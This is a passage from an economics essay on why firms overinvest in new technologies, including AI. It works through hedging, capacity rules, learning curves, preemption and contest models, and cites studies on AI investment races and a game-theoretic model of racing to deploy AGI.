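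The shareholders could have done this themselves by buying shares in the companies developing the technology. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1994), in *A Framework for Risk Management*, give the example of an investor in Dresser Industries, which supplied equipment to energy producers. He could protect himself from a fall in the oil price by also owning petrochemical companies, which benefit from cheap oil. Until the 1970s, finance specialists generally concluded from such examples that corporate hedging does shareholders no good. They were following Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, who had shown that in well-functioning markets a company creates value by investing well, however it finances the investment.

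Shareholders who own both companies in the patent example have another reason for doubt. The established company would pay up to $80 million a year to keep the newcomer out, but $50 million of that is profit the newcomer would otherwise have earned. Keeping the newcomer out is therefore worth only $30 million a year to these shareholders, before subtracting what either company spent on research.

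#### Costly outside finance

In *Risk Management* (1992), Froot, Scharfstein and Stein argue that hedging creates value if outside funding is more expensive for a company than its own cash. Investors can't easily tell what a company is worth, so when it issues new shares, they suspect the company thinks the shares are overpriced. Lenders become wary once it has large debts. A company that runs short of cash may therefore give up good investments, and its shareholders can't undo that damage by rearranging their portfolios.

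Their later article illustrates this with an imaginary drug company that wants to spend $200 million on research, which would bring in $290 million in today's money. Depending on exchange rates, the company will have $100 million, $200 million or $300 million in cash, with equal probability, and it is unwilling or unable to raise more. If it has only $100 million to spend, its research will bring in $160 million. A currency hedge would pay the company $100 million in that case and cost it $100 million when it has $300 million, so the hedge itself makes nothing on average. But the payment would fund research that brings in another $130 million, while the cost would come out of spare cash, so the company would gain $10 million on average.

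Froot and colleagues add that an oil company has less need to hedge than the drug company, because when the oil price falls it has less cash but also less reason to look for oil. By contrast, if a disruptive technology succeeds, an established company may earn less cash from its old business just when it has most reason to invest in the new one.

How much this matters depends on how severely companies cut back when cash is short. Froot and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, who found that companies cut capital expenditure by roughly 35 cents for each dollar of lost cash flow. Some of those cuts may have been sensible, since a company whose sales are falling often has fewer good projects. Very profitable companies with little debt should find it easier to borrow than the imaginary drug company did.

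This is a better argument for hedging than for spending heavily on the technology itself. A company could protect its future investments by keeping more cash or by buying shares in newcomers, which it could sell when it needed the money. A factory for an unproven product protects them less well, because it uses up cash now. If the product succeeds, the factory will probably need more cash before it returns any.

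#### Assets that only the firm can combine

A company may also own things that are worth more when combined with the new technology, such as a brand, a sales force or long experience with a type of customer. In *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments*, Smit and Trigeorgis observe that the same opportunity can be worth more to one firm than to another. One firm may be able to charge more because of its reputation, and another to expand more cheaply because of skills it already has.

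If the firm with the $10 million stake could use its existing customers to earn $30 million from a success instead of $20 million, the stake would be worth $15 million on average. Shareholders couldn't get the extra $5 million by buying shares in a newcomer that lacked those customers. This answers their objection, but it also makes the stake a profitable investment that the firm should buy whether or not it reduces risk.

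The combination is closer to insurance when the old assets would lose their value without the new technology. A carmaker's dealers, for example, are worth little if customers want electric cars and the carmaker has none to sell. Developing its own electric car might prevent that loss, while owning shares in an electric-car company would only compensate the carmaker's shareholders for some of it. The carmaker still has to compare the cost of developing a car with the cost of licensing the technology or buying the parts from a supplier.

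Some corporate hedging may mainly benefit managers. Boyer, Boyer and Garcia (2011) include managers' own risk aversion among the standard explanations for hedging, along with taxes and the costs of financial distress. An executive usually has only one job, and may spend shareholders' money to protect it from a new technology, even though the shareholders have already protected themselves by owning shares in many companies.

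### Putting a figure on the loss

The newsvendor rule depends on an accurate estimate of Cu. Van Mieghem notes that the cost of a shortage often includes lost goodwill, which is very hard to quantify, and that marketing managers may argue for ample capacity by claiming that a lost customer never returns. If such a manager persuades the firm that a shortage costs 9 times as much as idle capacity instead of 3 times, the firm's capacity target rises from the 75th to the 90th percentile, and a ratio of 99 would raise it to the 99th.

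The effect on spending can be large for an unproven technology, because its demand may have a small chance of being enormous. Suppose demand averages 100 units and follows an exponential distribution, in which small outcomes are the most likely but very large ones are possible. The firm would build 139 units to meet demand up to the 75th percentile, 230 for the 90th and 461 for the 99th. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which estimate of the loss was wrong, and most outcomes would leave much of the capacity idle whichever estimate the firm used.

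If the loss is infinite, the rule requires enough capacity for the highest possible demand, whatever it costs. Goswami's comparison of falling behind with overinvesting comes close to this, and Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have made milder versions of it. But the end of a company is a finite loss to its shareholders, who can lose no more than the company is worth. The spending also has to reduce the danger. As insurance, it is worth at most

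(the loss from falling behind) × (the reduction in the probability of falling behind).

Suppose a company worth $500 billion would lose 60 per cent of its value by falling behind. If a building programme would lower the probability of this from 30 to 20 per cent, the protection is worth 10 per cent of $300 billion, or $30 billion. If the programme costs $80 billion, the profits it would earn apart from this protection have to cover the other $50 billion. The reduction in probability is the hardest of these figures to estimate, and it may be close to zero if rivals respond by building more.

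### When the insurance can bankrupt the firm

The simple rule also treats every dollar of loss alike, but a loss that makes a firm insolvent brings further costs. The firm has to pay lawyers, loses customers, and may have to sell specialised equipment cheaply. Kouvelis and Zhao (2016), in *Supply chain contract design under financial constraints and bankruptcy costs*, distinguish fixed default costs, which are enough to reverse a decision, from those that grow with a firm's sales.

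Suppose a firm can borrow to add up to 20 units of capacity. There is a 40 per cent chance that demand will be high enough to use them all, in which case each unit earns $3 billion. Otherwise each unit loses $1 billion. The firm's assets exceed its debts by $18 billion, so it can survive a loss of $15 billion but not one of $20 billion. Bankruptcy would destroy a further $25 billion of value.

| $ billion | Add 15 units | Add 20 units |
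|---|---|---|
| Result if demand is high (40%) | 45 | 60 |
| Result if demand is low (60%) | −15 | −20 |
| Average, ignoring bankruptcy | 9 | 12 |
| Average, including bankruptcy | 9 | −3 |

Under the newsvendor rule, the firm would add all 20 units, because the 75th percentile of demand falls in the high outcome. Before bankruptcy costs, this would gain it $12 billion on average. But it would also have a 60 per cent chance of going bankrupt, which lowers the average by $15 billion, to a loss of $3 billion. The firm should add 15 units instead, even though it may have to turn some customers away.

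The owners might still prefer 20 units if they can borrow cheaply. They can lose no more than their own $18 billion, and the lenders bear any loss beyond that. If the lenders have overlooked this danger, the owners gain about $13 billion on average. Lenders who understand the plan will charge a higher interest rate, and the owners then bear the expected cost of bankruptcy.

Adding nothing may also put a firm at risk of bankruptcy. In the table, a firm that adds nothing only loses some profit when demand is high. If missing that demand would also bankrupt it, adding nothing has an average bankruptcy cost of $10 billion (40 per cent of $25 billion). Adding 20 units is then $7 billion better than adding nothing, which reverses the decision again. But adding 15 units would be $19 billion better than adding nothing, provided that 15 were enough to keep the firm in business. A firm that fears for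 its survival should therefore work out the smallest expansion that would save it.

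## Theory: learning curves and skills that must be built early

The newsvendor rule takes the cost of a unit as given. In many industries, though, a firm's unit costs fall as it produces more, so a firm that delays investing also delays the practice that would make its product cheap enough to sell. Similarly, a firm that does no research may be unable to use others' research.

### Wright's curve

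In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs showing that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as a factory completed more of them. On logarithmic scales his curves looked like straight lines, which means that cost fell by the same percentage each time cumulative output doubled. The relation is usually written as

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b).

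Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With a learning rate of 20 per cent this factor is 0.8, so b is log(1/0.8)/log 2, or about 0.32.

If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the third 70 and the fourth 64. A firm that sells them at 60 each loses about 74 on the four. The fifth costs just under 60, so the firm makes a small profit on it and a larger one on each later unit. It recovers its early losses with the thirteenth unit, and the twentieth costs 38. If the firm makes four units a year for five years, its total profit is 152, which has a present value of 97 with later years discounted at 10 per cent a year.

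A quoted learning rate is easy to misread. The *Cumulative Average Formulation*, in a guide by the US government's auditors, GAO, applies the formula as Wright did, to the average cost of all the units so far. If the first ten units average $100 and the learning rate is 10 per cent, the first twenty average $90 and the first forty $81. Applied this way, a 20 per cent rate would mean that the firm in the example lost only 16 on its first four units and recovered the money by the fifth.

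In chip factories, the savings come from producing fewer faulty chips. Irwin and Klenow explain in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) that as much as 90 per cent of output may be faulty early in a chip's production, and that this share can fall below 10 per cent with experience. A firm may therefore pay to make ten chips for each good one at first, but little more than one later. They estimate a learning rate of about 20 per cent for memory chips, but caution that the improvement may require managers' attention as well as repetition.

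### Selling below cost

A firm normally won't sell a unit for less than it costs to make. Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, analysed how this changes when a firm's costs depend on how much it has already produced. When deciding how much to make today, the firm should also count what the extra practice will save it on later units, and those savings can justify selling below current cost.

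The firm in the example plans to make 20 units. Ignoring interest, making one more at any time raises its total cost by the cost of the twenty-first unit, which is 37.5. This is true even if it makes the extra unit at the end of the first year, when its production cost is 59.6, because every later unit then comes one place further down the learning curve and costs less. With interest at 10 per cent, those later savings are worth 18.4, so the extra unit adds 41.2 to the firm's costs. The firm should accept any price above that, provided it doesn't have to cut the price to its other customers.

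The early loss of 74 can therefore be a sound investment in know-how, but only if the firm makes the later sales. A firm that sells 12 units instead of 20 never quite gets its money back. Managers who want to sell below cost can justify a very low price by forecasting enough future volume, just as they can justify extra capacity by exaggerating the cost of a shortage.

Firms may not know the learning rate either. *Uncertainty in Learning Curves* argues that the usual reasoning can then make early entry look better or worse than it is. In the example, the rate could be 10 or 30 per cent with equal probability, instead of a certain 20. At 30 per cent, the five years of production are worth 348. At 10 per cent, each of the 20 units costs more than 60, and the firm loses 116 in the first year. If it stops then, its average gain across the two cases is about 116, compared with 97 at a certain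 20 per cent. If it continues to the end, it loses 236 in the bad case and the average gain falls to 56.

The firm could tell the two cases apart as early as its second unit, which costs either 70 or 90. But to do so it must measure its current costs, which is hard when the same engineers and machines also work on other products.

A firm without competitors may be more cautious about these early losses than is best for society. Fudenberg and Tirole (1983) showed in *Learning-by-Doing and Market Performance* that a monopolist learns more slowly than is socially best, because it holds back output to keep its price up and because customers get part of the benefit if its costs later fall.

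### When a lead grows

Two firms on the same learning curve will both want the early sales. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, model two firms that sell somewhat different products to one buyer after another, without knowing which product the next buyer will prefer. A firm that makes a sale has lower costs when it competes for the next buyer. But its rival also has a reason to quote a low price, because it has more left to learn.

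Cabral and Riordan define increasing dominance as the leader being more likely than its rival to win the next sale. In a stronger version, the leader's chances keep rising as its lead grows. They prove that the stronger version holds if the firms care either very little or a great deal about future profits. Between these extremes a lead need not grow, which they show with counterexamples in which a firm has nothing more to learn after two sales.

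Cabral and Riordan find that when the stronger version holds, society gains from the learning, but the firms would be better off if there were nothing to learn. This is true even though a growing lead seems like an excellent reason to spend early.

Suppose, for example, that the winner of the first sale goes on to earn 70 and the loser 20. Winning is worth 50 more than losing, so each firm will cut its first price by up to 50 to win. If the buyer sees the products as nearly identical, competition pushes the cut close to 50, leaving the winner with about 20, the same as the loser. If each firm would have earned 30 in a market with nothing to learn, the learning curve has cost them about 10 each. Neither firm has made a private overinvestment, because each price cut was the best response to the other. Together they have made a collective overinvestment, but it is not an overinvestment for society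 if buyers gain more than the firms lose.

Rivalry can also bring production forward. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, output rises over time if firms ignore their effect on each other. If they account for it, they may produce so much early that output later falls. A leader may also gain from pricing low enough to make its rival leave the market, if leaving saves the rival some fixed costs. Cabral and Riordan base their theory of predatory pricing on this incentive.

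### When early practice gives no advantage

The first firm's venture was worth 97 because the firm kept everything it learned and sold 20 units at 60. The value changes a great deal if the firm loses some of what it learned, or if the number of units or the price is different.

| What happens | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| The firm keeps its know-how and sells for five years | 97 |
| A rival copies the first year's lessons and the price falls to 50 | −30 |
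| The firm loses half its experience at the end of each year | −56 |
| A new technology replaces the product after three years | −13 |
| The firm waits three years and buys a mature version | up to 103 |

In the second row, a rival hires the firm's engineers after the first year and starts with a unit cost of 60 instead of 100. Both firms then sell four units a year at 50 and each earn profits worth 44, but the pioneer has already lost 74. Leaks are usually less complete than this. Irwin and Klenow found that chipmakers learned about a third as much from another firm's output as from their own, and at that ratio the rival's first unit would cost 76. They also point out that when know-how leaks, firms may produce less than would be best for society, because part of the benefit goes to others.

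A firm can lose experience when skilled workers leave or its factory stands idle. If it loses half its experience each year, it begins the second year with the experience of two units instead of four. However long it continues at this pace, its unit cost never falls below 51. It makes a profit from the third year, but too little to repay the earlier losses within five years.

A firm can also fail to pass experience between its own factories. Irwin and Klenow cite IBM engineers who regularly compared results from chip plants in Germany and the United States, which improved both. They also cite a study of Japanese chipmakers that found lessons transferred only partly, because output often depended on conditions at a particular plant. If the firm in the example divided its 20 units between two plants that learned nothing from each other, it would lose 63 before discounting, instead of earning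 152. A firm that expands quickly at several sites may therefore learn less than its total output suggests.

When a better technology arrives after three years, the firm has sold 12 units and has not yet recovered its money. It may still have gained something if its skills carry over to the new technology, but Irwin and Klenow found that chipmakers carried little over from one generation of memory chips to the next. In 2016, Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas found something similar among European mobile operators, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. The pioneers of second-generation networks gained advantages in market share and profit, but lost both when the third generation came.

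The last row of the table is a different kind of problem because the pioneer need not lose money. Suppose that equipment makers learn from the industry's first customers and, after three years, sell a machine that makes each unit for 42 from the start. A firm that waits for this machine and then sells four units a year for the remaining two years has an opportunity worth 103 before it pays for the machine. If the machine costs less than about 9, waiting is better than going first. Going first would then be a private overinvestment, even though its net present value is 97. But if customer loyalty to the pioneer halved the latecomer's sales, waiting would be worth at most 52, and the firm should go first.

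Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, include free riding and abrupt changes in technology among the disadvantages of going first. They add that an established firm may struggle to adapt when its environment changes. A workforce that has spent years perfecting one process may be slower to adopt its replacement than one with no habits to unlearn.

Lieberman has since told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He thinks very large companies should probably aim to be fast followers, entering soon after a pioneer has paid to create the market. That spares them the pioneer's losses, but they still have to recognise which pioneer is worth following and be able to copy it quickly.

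### The two faces of research

Economists have usually treated research as a way of making discoveries. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms also do it to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) they argued that a firm's ability to recognise and use this outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects.

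In their 1989 model, a firm's stock of useful knowledge is

M + γ(θS + T).

M is the firm's own research, S is its rivals' research, θ is the share of rivals' research that leaks out, and T is the knowledge available from outside the industry. The firm can use only a fraction, γ, of this outside knowledge, and that fraction rises as the firm does more research of its own.

Suppose γ, the share of outside knowledge a firm can use, equals M/(M + 20), where M is the firm's own research, and there are 100 units of outside knowledge. A firm that does no research learns nothing. With 5 units of its own research, it can use a fifth of the outside knowledge, for a total of 25 units. With 20, it can use half, for a total of 70. The additional 15 units of research therefore raise its total knowledge by 45 units. If rivals' secrets leak more freely and the outside pool doubles to 200, the same 15 units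 raise the total by 75.

The traditional argument was that leaks discourage research because rivals get the results without paying. Cohen and Levinthal accept that effect, but in their model leaks also encourage a firm to do its own research so that it can understand what rivals have found. They show that total research in an industry can rise as a result. A laboratory that has never produced a successful product may therefore be worth its cost because it helps the firm use other firms' discoveries.

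The same arithmetic also limits the argument. The first 5 units of research bring in 25 units of knowledge, but raising research from 35 to 40 units adds only 8. A firm that wants to follow a field may need a competent research group or a pilot that teaches its staff the basics, but it doesn't need to build several factories for either.

#### Skill, forecasts and lockout

Cohen and Levinthal's *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm* (1994) adds that a firm with absorptive capacity can predict more accurately how a technology will develop. This advantage can matter even when all firms see the same news.

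Suppose a technology costs 30 to adopt, brings in 100 if it works, and has a one in five chance of working. Without further information, a firm should decline it, because adopting it would lose 10 on average. Two firms then examine a prototype. Whether the technology is good or bad, the experienced firm judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time and the inexperienced firm 60 per cent. If both find it promising, the experienced firm should adopt it, because its estimated chance of success rises to 69 per cent. The inexperienced firm should still decline, because its estimate rises to only 27 per cent, below the 30 per cent it needs to break even.

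The experienced firm's judgement is worth about 10 for each such opportunity, before the cost of acquiring it. The inexperienced firm gains nothing by looking, so it has little reason to keep looking, and it learns nothing that would improve its judgement next time. Cohen and Levinthal call the eventual result lockout. A firm that neglects a field early may later find that it isn't worth entering, even after major advances, because it has too much to catch up on. This can happen without any manager making a mistake. Cohen and Levinthal also doubt that hiring experts can always solve the problem, since part of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own products, procedures and people.

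*Comments on "Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm"* (1997) objects that the 1994 paper's model leaves out a firm's ability to defend itself against an outside technology, which the critics consider a key part of absorptive capacity. They also find the model's assumptions about profit inconsistent with its assumptions about how skilfully the firm estimates probabilities. These objections don't affect the prototype example, which doesn't use the model but does depend on the gap between 90 and 60 per cent. If nobody can judge a technology much better than chance at this stage, a firm doesn't have this reason to build its expertise early.

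### Why know-how first looks like waste

Firms that adopt a new technology also have to train staff, reorganise work and develop new products around it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain how this affects economic statistics for technologies with many uses, such as computers and artificial intelligence. The training and reorganisation create lasting assets, but accountants and statisticians record most of the spending as a running cost.

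Suppose a company that makes a profit of 100 a year spends 60 in each of two years on retraining its staff and redesigning their work, then saves 50 a year for five years. At a 10 per cent discount rate the project is worthwhile, with a net present value of 58. Yet the company reports profits of 40 in each of the first two years and 150 in each of the next five. If it treated the know-how as an asset and wrote it off over the five years of savings, it would report 100 in each of the first two years and 126 in each of the next five.

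Productivity, or output relative to the labour and capital that produce it, follows a similar path. At first, employees spend part of their time creating know-how that nobody counts as output, so measured productivity falls. Later, the know-how helps produce goods and services but nobody counts it as an input, so productivity appears to rise by more than it really has. The resulting curve is roughly J-shaped. Across an economy, measured productivity growth is too low while unrecorded investment is growing fast compared with the existing stock of know-how, and too high once firms are mainly using what they have.

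Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that correcting for the know-how connected with computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017. They could not observe this know-how directly, so they inferred its value from what investors paid for companies that owned such hardware and software. The correction is therefore too large if investors were too optimistic.

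A company that spent the same 60 a year on useless training would also report a profit of 40 in each of the first two years. An early dip in profits therefore doesn't show whether an investment will pay off. The two companies' accounts differ from the third year, when the company with useful training earns 150 and the other returns to 100. Before then, an outsider could tell them apart only by looking at the work itself, for instance at whether the retrained staff complete an order in fewer hours than before.

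## Theory: how sound separate decisions add up to a glut

A firm deciding how much to spend usually takes its rivals' plans as given. But its spending changes the value of theirs, and it has no reason to count the profits it takes from them. An industry can therefore build far too much even if every firm calculates correctly.

### Two firms that would both rather hold back

Suppose two firms each earn $100 million, and either can invest $30 million in a new technology. If only one invests, it takes $50 million of profit from the other. If both invest, neither takes anything.

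| $ million (first firm, second firm) | Second firm holds back | Second firm invests |
|---|---|---|
| First firm holds back | 100, 100 | 50, 120 |
| First firm invests | 120, 50 | 70, 70 |

If the second firm holds back, the first earns $120 million by investing and $100 million by holding back. If the second firm invests, the first earns $70 million by investing and $50 million by holding back. Investing earns the first firm $20 million more in either case, and the same reasoning applies to the second. Both therefore invest and earn $70 million each, though each would have earned $100 million if both had held back.

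The firms overinvest as a group, even though each firm's investment is rational on its own. The same is true of the price cuts two firms make when competing for early sales on a learning curve. The overinvestment costs the firms $60 million in total, but the table includes only their profits. If the investments also gave customers $80 million worth of improvements that the firms couldn't charge for, society would be $20 million better off.

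Goswami describes heavy spending on AI as the dominant choice for any large firm, meaning the best choice whatever its rivals do. Whether that is true depends on the sums involved. If the technology took only $25 million from a rival, a firm that invested alone would end up with $95 million, and both firms would hold back. They would also hold back if the technology still took $50 million but cost $60 million. So the claim that a firm must match its rivals becomes harder to defend as the cost of matching them grows.

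The two firms could agree to hold back, but competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly limiting capacity, and each firm would gain by breaking the agreement. Restraint is more likely to last if the firms face the same choice every year and each can see what the other is building, because a firm that invests can then expect its rival to respond.

### How the fear of being second brings the date forward

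The firms in the table choose only whether to invest. With a new technology, firms also choose when to adopt it. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), by Jennifer Reinganum, describes the trade-off in which a firm can take profits from a rival by adopting first but may pay less for the technology if it waits. In Reinganum's analysis, firms commit to adoption dates in advance and end up adopting at different times.

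Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, asked what happens if firms can change their plans in response to each other. Suppose the market for a new product will disappear in ten years, and the first firm to build a plant will earn $20 million a year until then. A plant gets cheaper to build every year. The second firm gets a side market worth $10 million, no matter when the first plant is built. Ignoring interest, the first firm's position is as follows.

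| Years until the first plant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts ($ million) | 200 | 180 | 160 | 140 | 120 | 100 |
| Cost of the plant | 210 | 170 | 130 | 100 | 75 | 60 |
| Profit from being first | −10 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 40 |

A firm without a rival would build after four years and make $45 million. If a rival has the same plan, one of them will make $45 million and the other only $10 million. Either firm could make sure of being first by building a day earlier, which would cost it almost nothing, but its rival can foresee this and build a day before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date on which it is better to be first than second, so the date moves earlier until the first firm builds after only one year. At that point being first is worth $10 million, the same as being second, so neither firm gains by building any earlier.

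This is the rent equalisation in the paper's title. A rent is a profit above what a firm needs to make an investment worthwhile. The firms' joint profit falls from $55 million to $20 million, because they pay $95 million more for the plant than they would have after four years and recover only $60 million of this from three more years of sales. A firm that held out for the lower price would have come second and earned no more, so it is not reckless to pay $170 million for a plant that will soon cost $75 million, though it might look so to an outsider. As in the earlier table, the $35 million is a loss to the firms, and customers who get the product three years sooner may gain more than that.

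Fudenberg and Tirole also found limits to this argument. With more than two firms, the threat of preemption need not make their profits equal. And if going first gains a firm little, two rivals can both wait and adopt the technology late, at the same time. Suppose each would make $30 million if both waited five years and then built. If a firm that built earlier would make at most $25 million because its rival would quickly follow, neither has reason to build early.

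A race can also end almost as soon as it starts. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start may be enough to make rivals give up if they cannot leapfrog the leader. The leader can then proceed at its own pace. A race becomes long and expensive only if the laggards believe they could still overtake, which is easier to believe when nobody knows which version of a technology will work.

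### What rivals do to the value of waiting

Preemption also weakens the argument for waiting until uncertainty clears up. In Pindyck's widget example, building the factory at once was worth $300 and waiting a year was worth $386. Suppose the market has room for only one factory and a rival may build it during that year. If the chance of this is above about 22 per cent, waiting is worth less than $300 and the firm should build now. Three rivals with a 10 per cent chance each would be enough, because the chance that at least one of them builds is 27 per cent.

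Steven Grenadier developed a general version in 2002, using a model in which several firms can add capacity as demand fluctuates. As competitors increase, the value of waiting shrinks, until firms invest at a net present value close to zero. Firms lose that value, but society may lose little or nothing, because part of what a monopolist gains by waiting comes from keeping supply short and prices high.

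Rivalry can also delay spending. Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that two firms considering a risky research project, with a patent for whichever succeeds first, may both wait longer than a single firm would. Each knows that the other will start as soon as it does, so starting would set off a race without giving it a lead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, repeats Weeds's comparison with marathon runners who keep pace with one another and put off the sprint. According to Tan's summary, this outcome requires enough volatility and technological risk. The loss here comes from starting research too late, so we can't tell from rivalry alone whether an industry will spend too much or too little.

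Tan's own model, first posted in December 2025, is about a race that continues even though everyone expects to lose by it. Two "sovereign" players can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans do. Suppose that deployment costs 10 and has an even chance of success. Success is worth 40 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other, while failure is a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. Going first is then worth −40 on average:

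0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −40.

The player who lets the other go first can expect −50, because it bears the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Going first is better by 10, and would still be if the catastrophe cost 1,000, since both players would bear the larger cost. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the two positions would be equally bad, so neither player would have a reason to hurry.

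The −50 is based on the assumption that the other player will deploy regardless. If both held back, each would get zero, which is better than either result. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the first mover's gain. Tan's result therefore applies to players who have already ruled out mutual restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a related conclusion for firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

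### Contests

In many races, spending more improves a firm's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Economists model this as a contest in which every firm pays for its effort but only the winner gets the prize. In a common version, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

Suppose that two firms compete for a prize of 100. If one spends x and the other y, the first can expect

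100 × x/(x + y) − x.

A firm's best x is where the derivative of its average profit, 100y/(x + y)² − 1, equals zero. The firms are identical, so x and y are equal and each spends 25. If its rival spends 25, a firm makes an average profit of 25 by spending 25 itself, about 24.4 by spending 20 and about 24.5 by spending 30.

With n firms, each spends 100(n − 1)/n².

| Number of firms | Each firm spends | Total spending | Average profit per firm |
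|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but total spending rises. If spending doesn't change the size of the prize, the firms would do best as a group by spending almost nothing and drawing lots for it. By that standard the four firms overinvest by nearly 75, although each was right to enter and to spend what it did. Three of the four will also get nothing for their money, so in hindsight most firms in such a contest will have wasted their spending, even if every firm's decision was sound.

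The result also depends on how much spending affects a firm's chance of winning. If luck matters more than in this example, firms spend less. If the biggest spender is certain to win, two firms will on average spend 100 between them, the full value of the prize.

Firms also decide whether to enter the contest. Suppose that entry costs each firm a further 5. A fourth firm would enter, because it expects to make 6.25 before this cost, but a fifth would expect only 4 and stay out. The four firms would then spend 95 in total to compete for 100. N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston found in 1986 that free entry tends to bring in more firms than is best for society if each has to pay a set-up cost and gets its sales mainly from existing firms. They also took into account an opposing effect, which is that customers may benefit from a greater variety of products.

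### The AI build-out as a contest

*The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul, models AI investment as a contest to estimate how much AI companies might be overspending. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, published it. In the model, companies compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. A company can gain a head start by committing capital early, but it then risks AI bringing in less than it had hoped.

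The companies can finance this with debt and with "circular" stakes, in which a company invests in its own customer. For example, a cloud provider might buy shares in an AI developer that promises to buy computing power from the provider. Such links are common. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) found that 55 per cent of the investment AI firms received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms.

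In the model, both kinds of finance make a bust more likely and more damaging. If revenue disappoints, indebted companies may have to sell their hardware cheaply because, as with Pindyck's steel plant, the likely buyers are in the same trouble. A company that borrowed 60 per cent of the cost of its equipment loses all the money it put in if the resale value falls 40 per cent below cost. One company's failure can also spread to its lenders, investors and suppliers, and the paper finds this more likely when the network is more concentrated.

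Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters to match data from company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a baseline that the paper calls conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be efficient for society, so a third of their spending is excessive. If demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer additional sales, they invest about 3 times the efficient amount, and two thirds of their spending is excessive.

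A much simpler contest shows why elasticity matters. Suppose four firms divide the industry's revenue in proportion to their spending, and doubling total spending raises total revenue by 74 per cent. If they act separately, they spend about 2.4 times the amount that would maximise their joint profit. If doubling total spending raises revenue by only 41 per cent, the multiple rises to about 3.1, because a larger share of each firm's gain comes from the other three. The paper's multiples change in the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable with these because they measure spending against what is best for society.

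The loss in the working paper is the capital committed beyond what the technology's social returns justify, plus the damage from a bust. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses the same model to calculate a narrower figure, the sector's revenue minus its capital expenditure and debt payments. This surplus shrinks as companies commit more, and it could become negative if AI proves half as productive as hoped and some of the financing is withdrawn. A negative surplus would mean the sector had lost money, but the users of AI might still have gained more than the sector lost.

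The estimate of 1.5 is only as reliable as the assumption that a few companies will take most of the market. If many AI suppliers could prosper side by side, or if customers could switch between them easily, winning the contest would be worth less. Company accounts can show how much the companies spend and borrow, but not how many of them the market will eventually support. The multiple also doubles under a different assumption about demand, which suggests treating 1.5 as an illustration of what a contest could do rather than a measurement of waste. But the companies' belief that there will be only a few dominant positions is enough for the race to happen, even if that belief is wrong.

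### Overshooting a market of unknown size

An industry can build too much even without rivalry if firms can learn the size of the market only by building more than it can absorb. Joseph Zeira analysed such overshooting in 1999, and Alessandro Barbarino and Boyan Jovanovic developed the idea in 2007.

Suppose a new market can absorb between 1 and 10 units of capacity, with each size equally likely. A unit costs 40 and earns 100 if there is demand for it, but otherwise earns nothing. Firms add one unit at a time and see whether it sells before deciding on the next.

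The first unit is certain to sell. The second will sell unless the market's size is exactly 1, so it has a 90 per cent chance of selling and an expected gain of 50. If it sells, firms know that the size is at least 2 and can work out the odds for the third.

| Unit | Chance of selling, if all earlier units have sold | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 90% | 50 |
| 5th | 86% | 46 |
| 8th | 75% | 35 |
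| 10th | 50% | 10 |

Every expansion up to the tenth unit is a good bet, so firms continue until a unit fails to sell or they have built all ten. Every unit sells only if the market's size is exactly 10. In the other nine cases out of ten, the last unit goes unsold, even though its investor followed the same reasoning as the successful ones.

This glut is wasteful in hindsight, but the industry as a whole did not overinvest. On average it builds 6.4 units, sells 5.5 of them and makes a profit of 294. If it had avoided any risk of idle capacity, it would have stopped at one unit and made 60. No regulator or cartel could have done better without knowing the size of the market in advance.

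That changes if firms have to order capacity before they can see the results of one another's orders, as they may if a plant takes years to build. Suppose five units have sold and several firms are each considering one more. The market could absorb anything from zero to five additional units, with each number equally likely. If the firms could coordinate, they would order three, which would sell two units on average and earn an expected profit of 80. A fourth would have only a one in three chance of adding a sale, so it would bring in 33 on average and cost 40.

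But a firm acting alone considers whether its own unit will sell, not whether that unit will add to the industry's sales, and it has the same chance as the others of getting whatever customers there are. If six firms each order a unit, they can expect to sell 2.5 between them, which brings in an average of almost 42 for each firm, slightly more than its cost of 40. Six firms therefore order a unit even though they know the market has room for five at most. Their expected joint profit falls from 80 to 10, and this time the glut is a collective overinvestment, because uncertainty has combined with business stealing.

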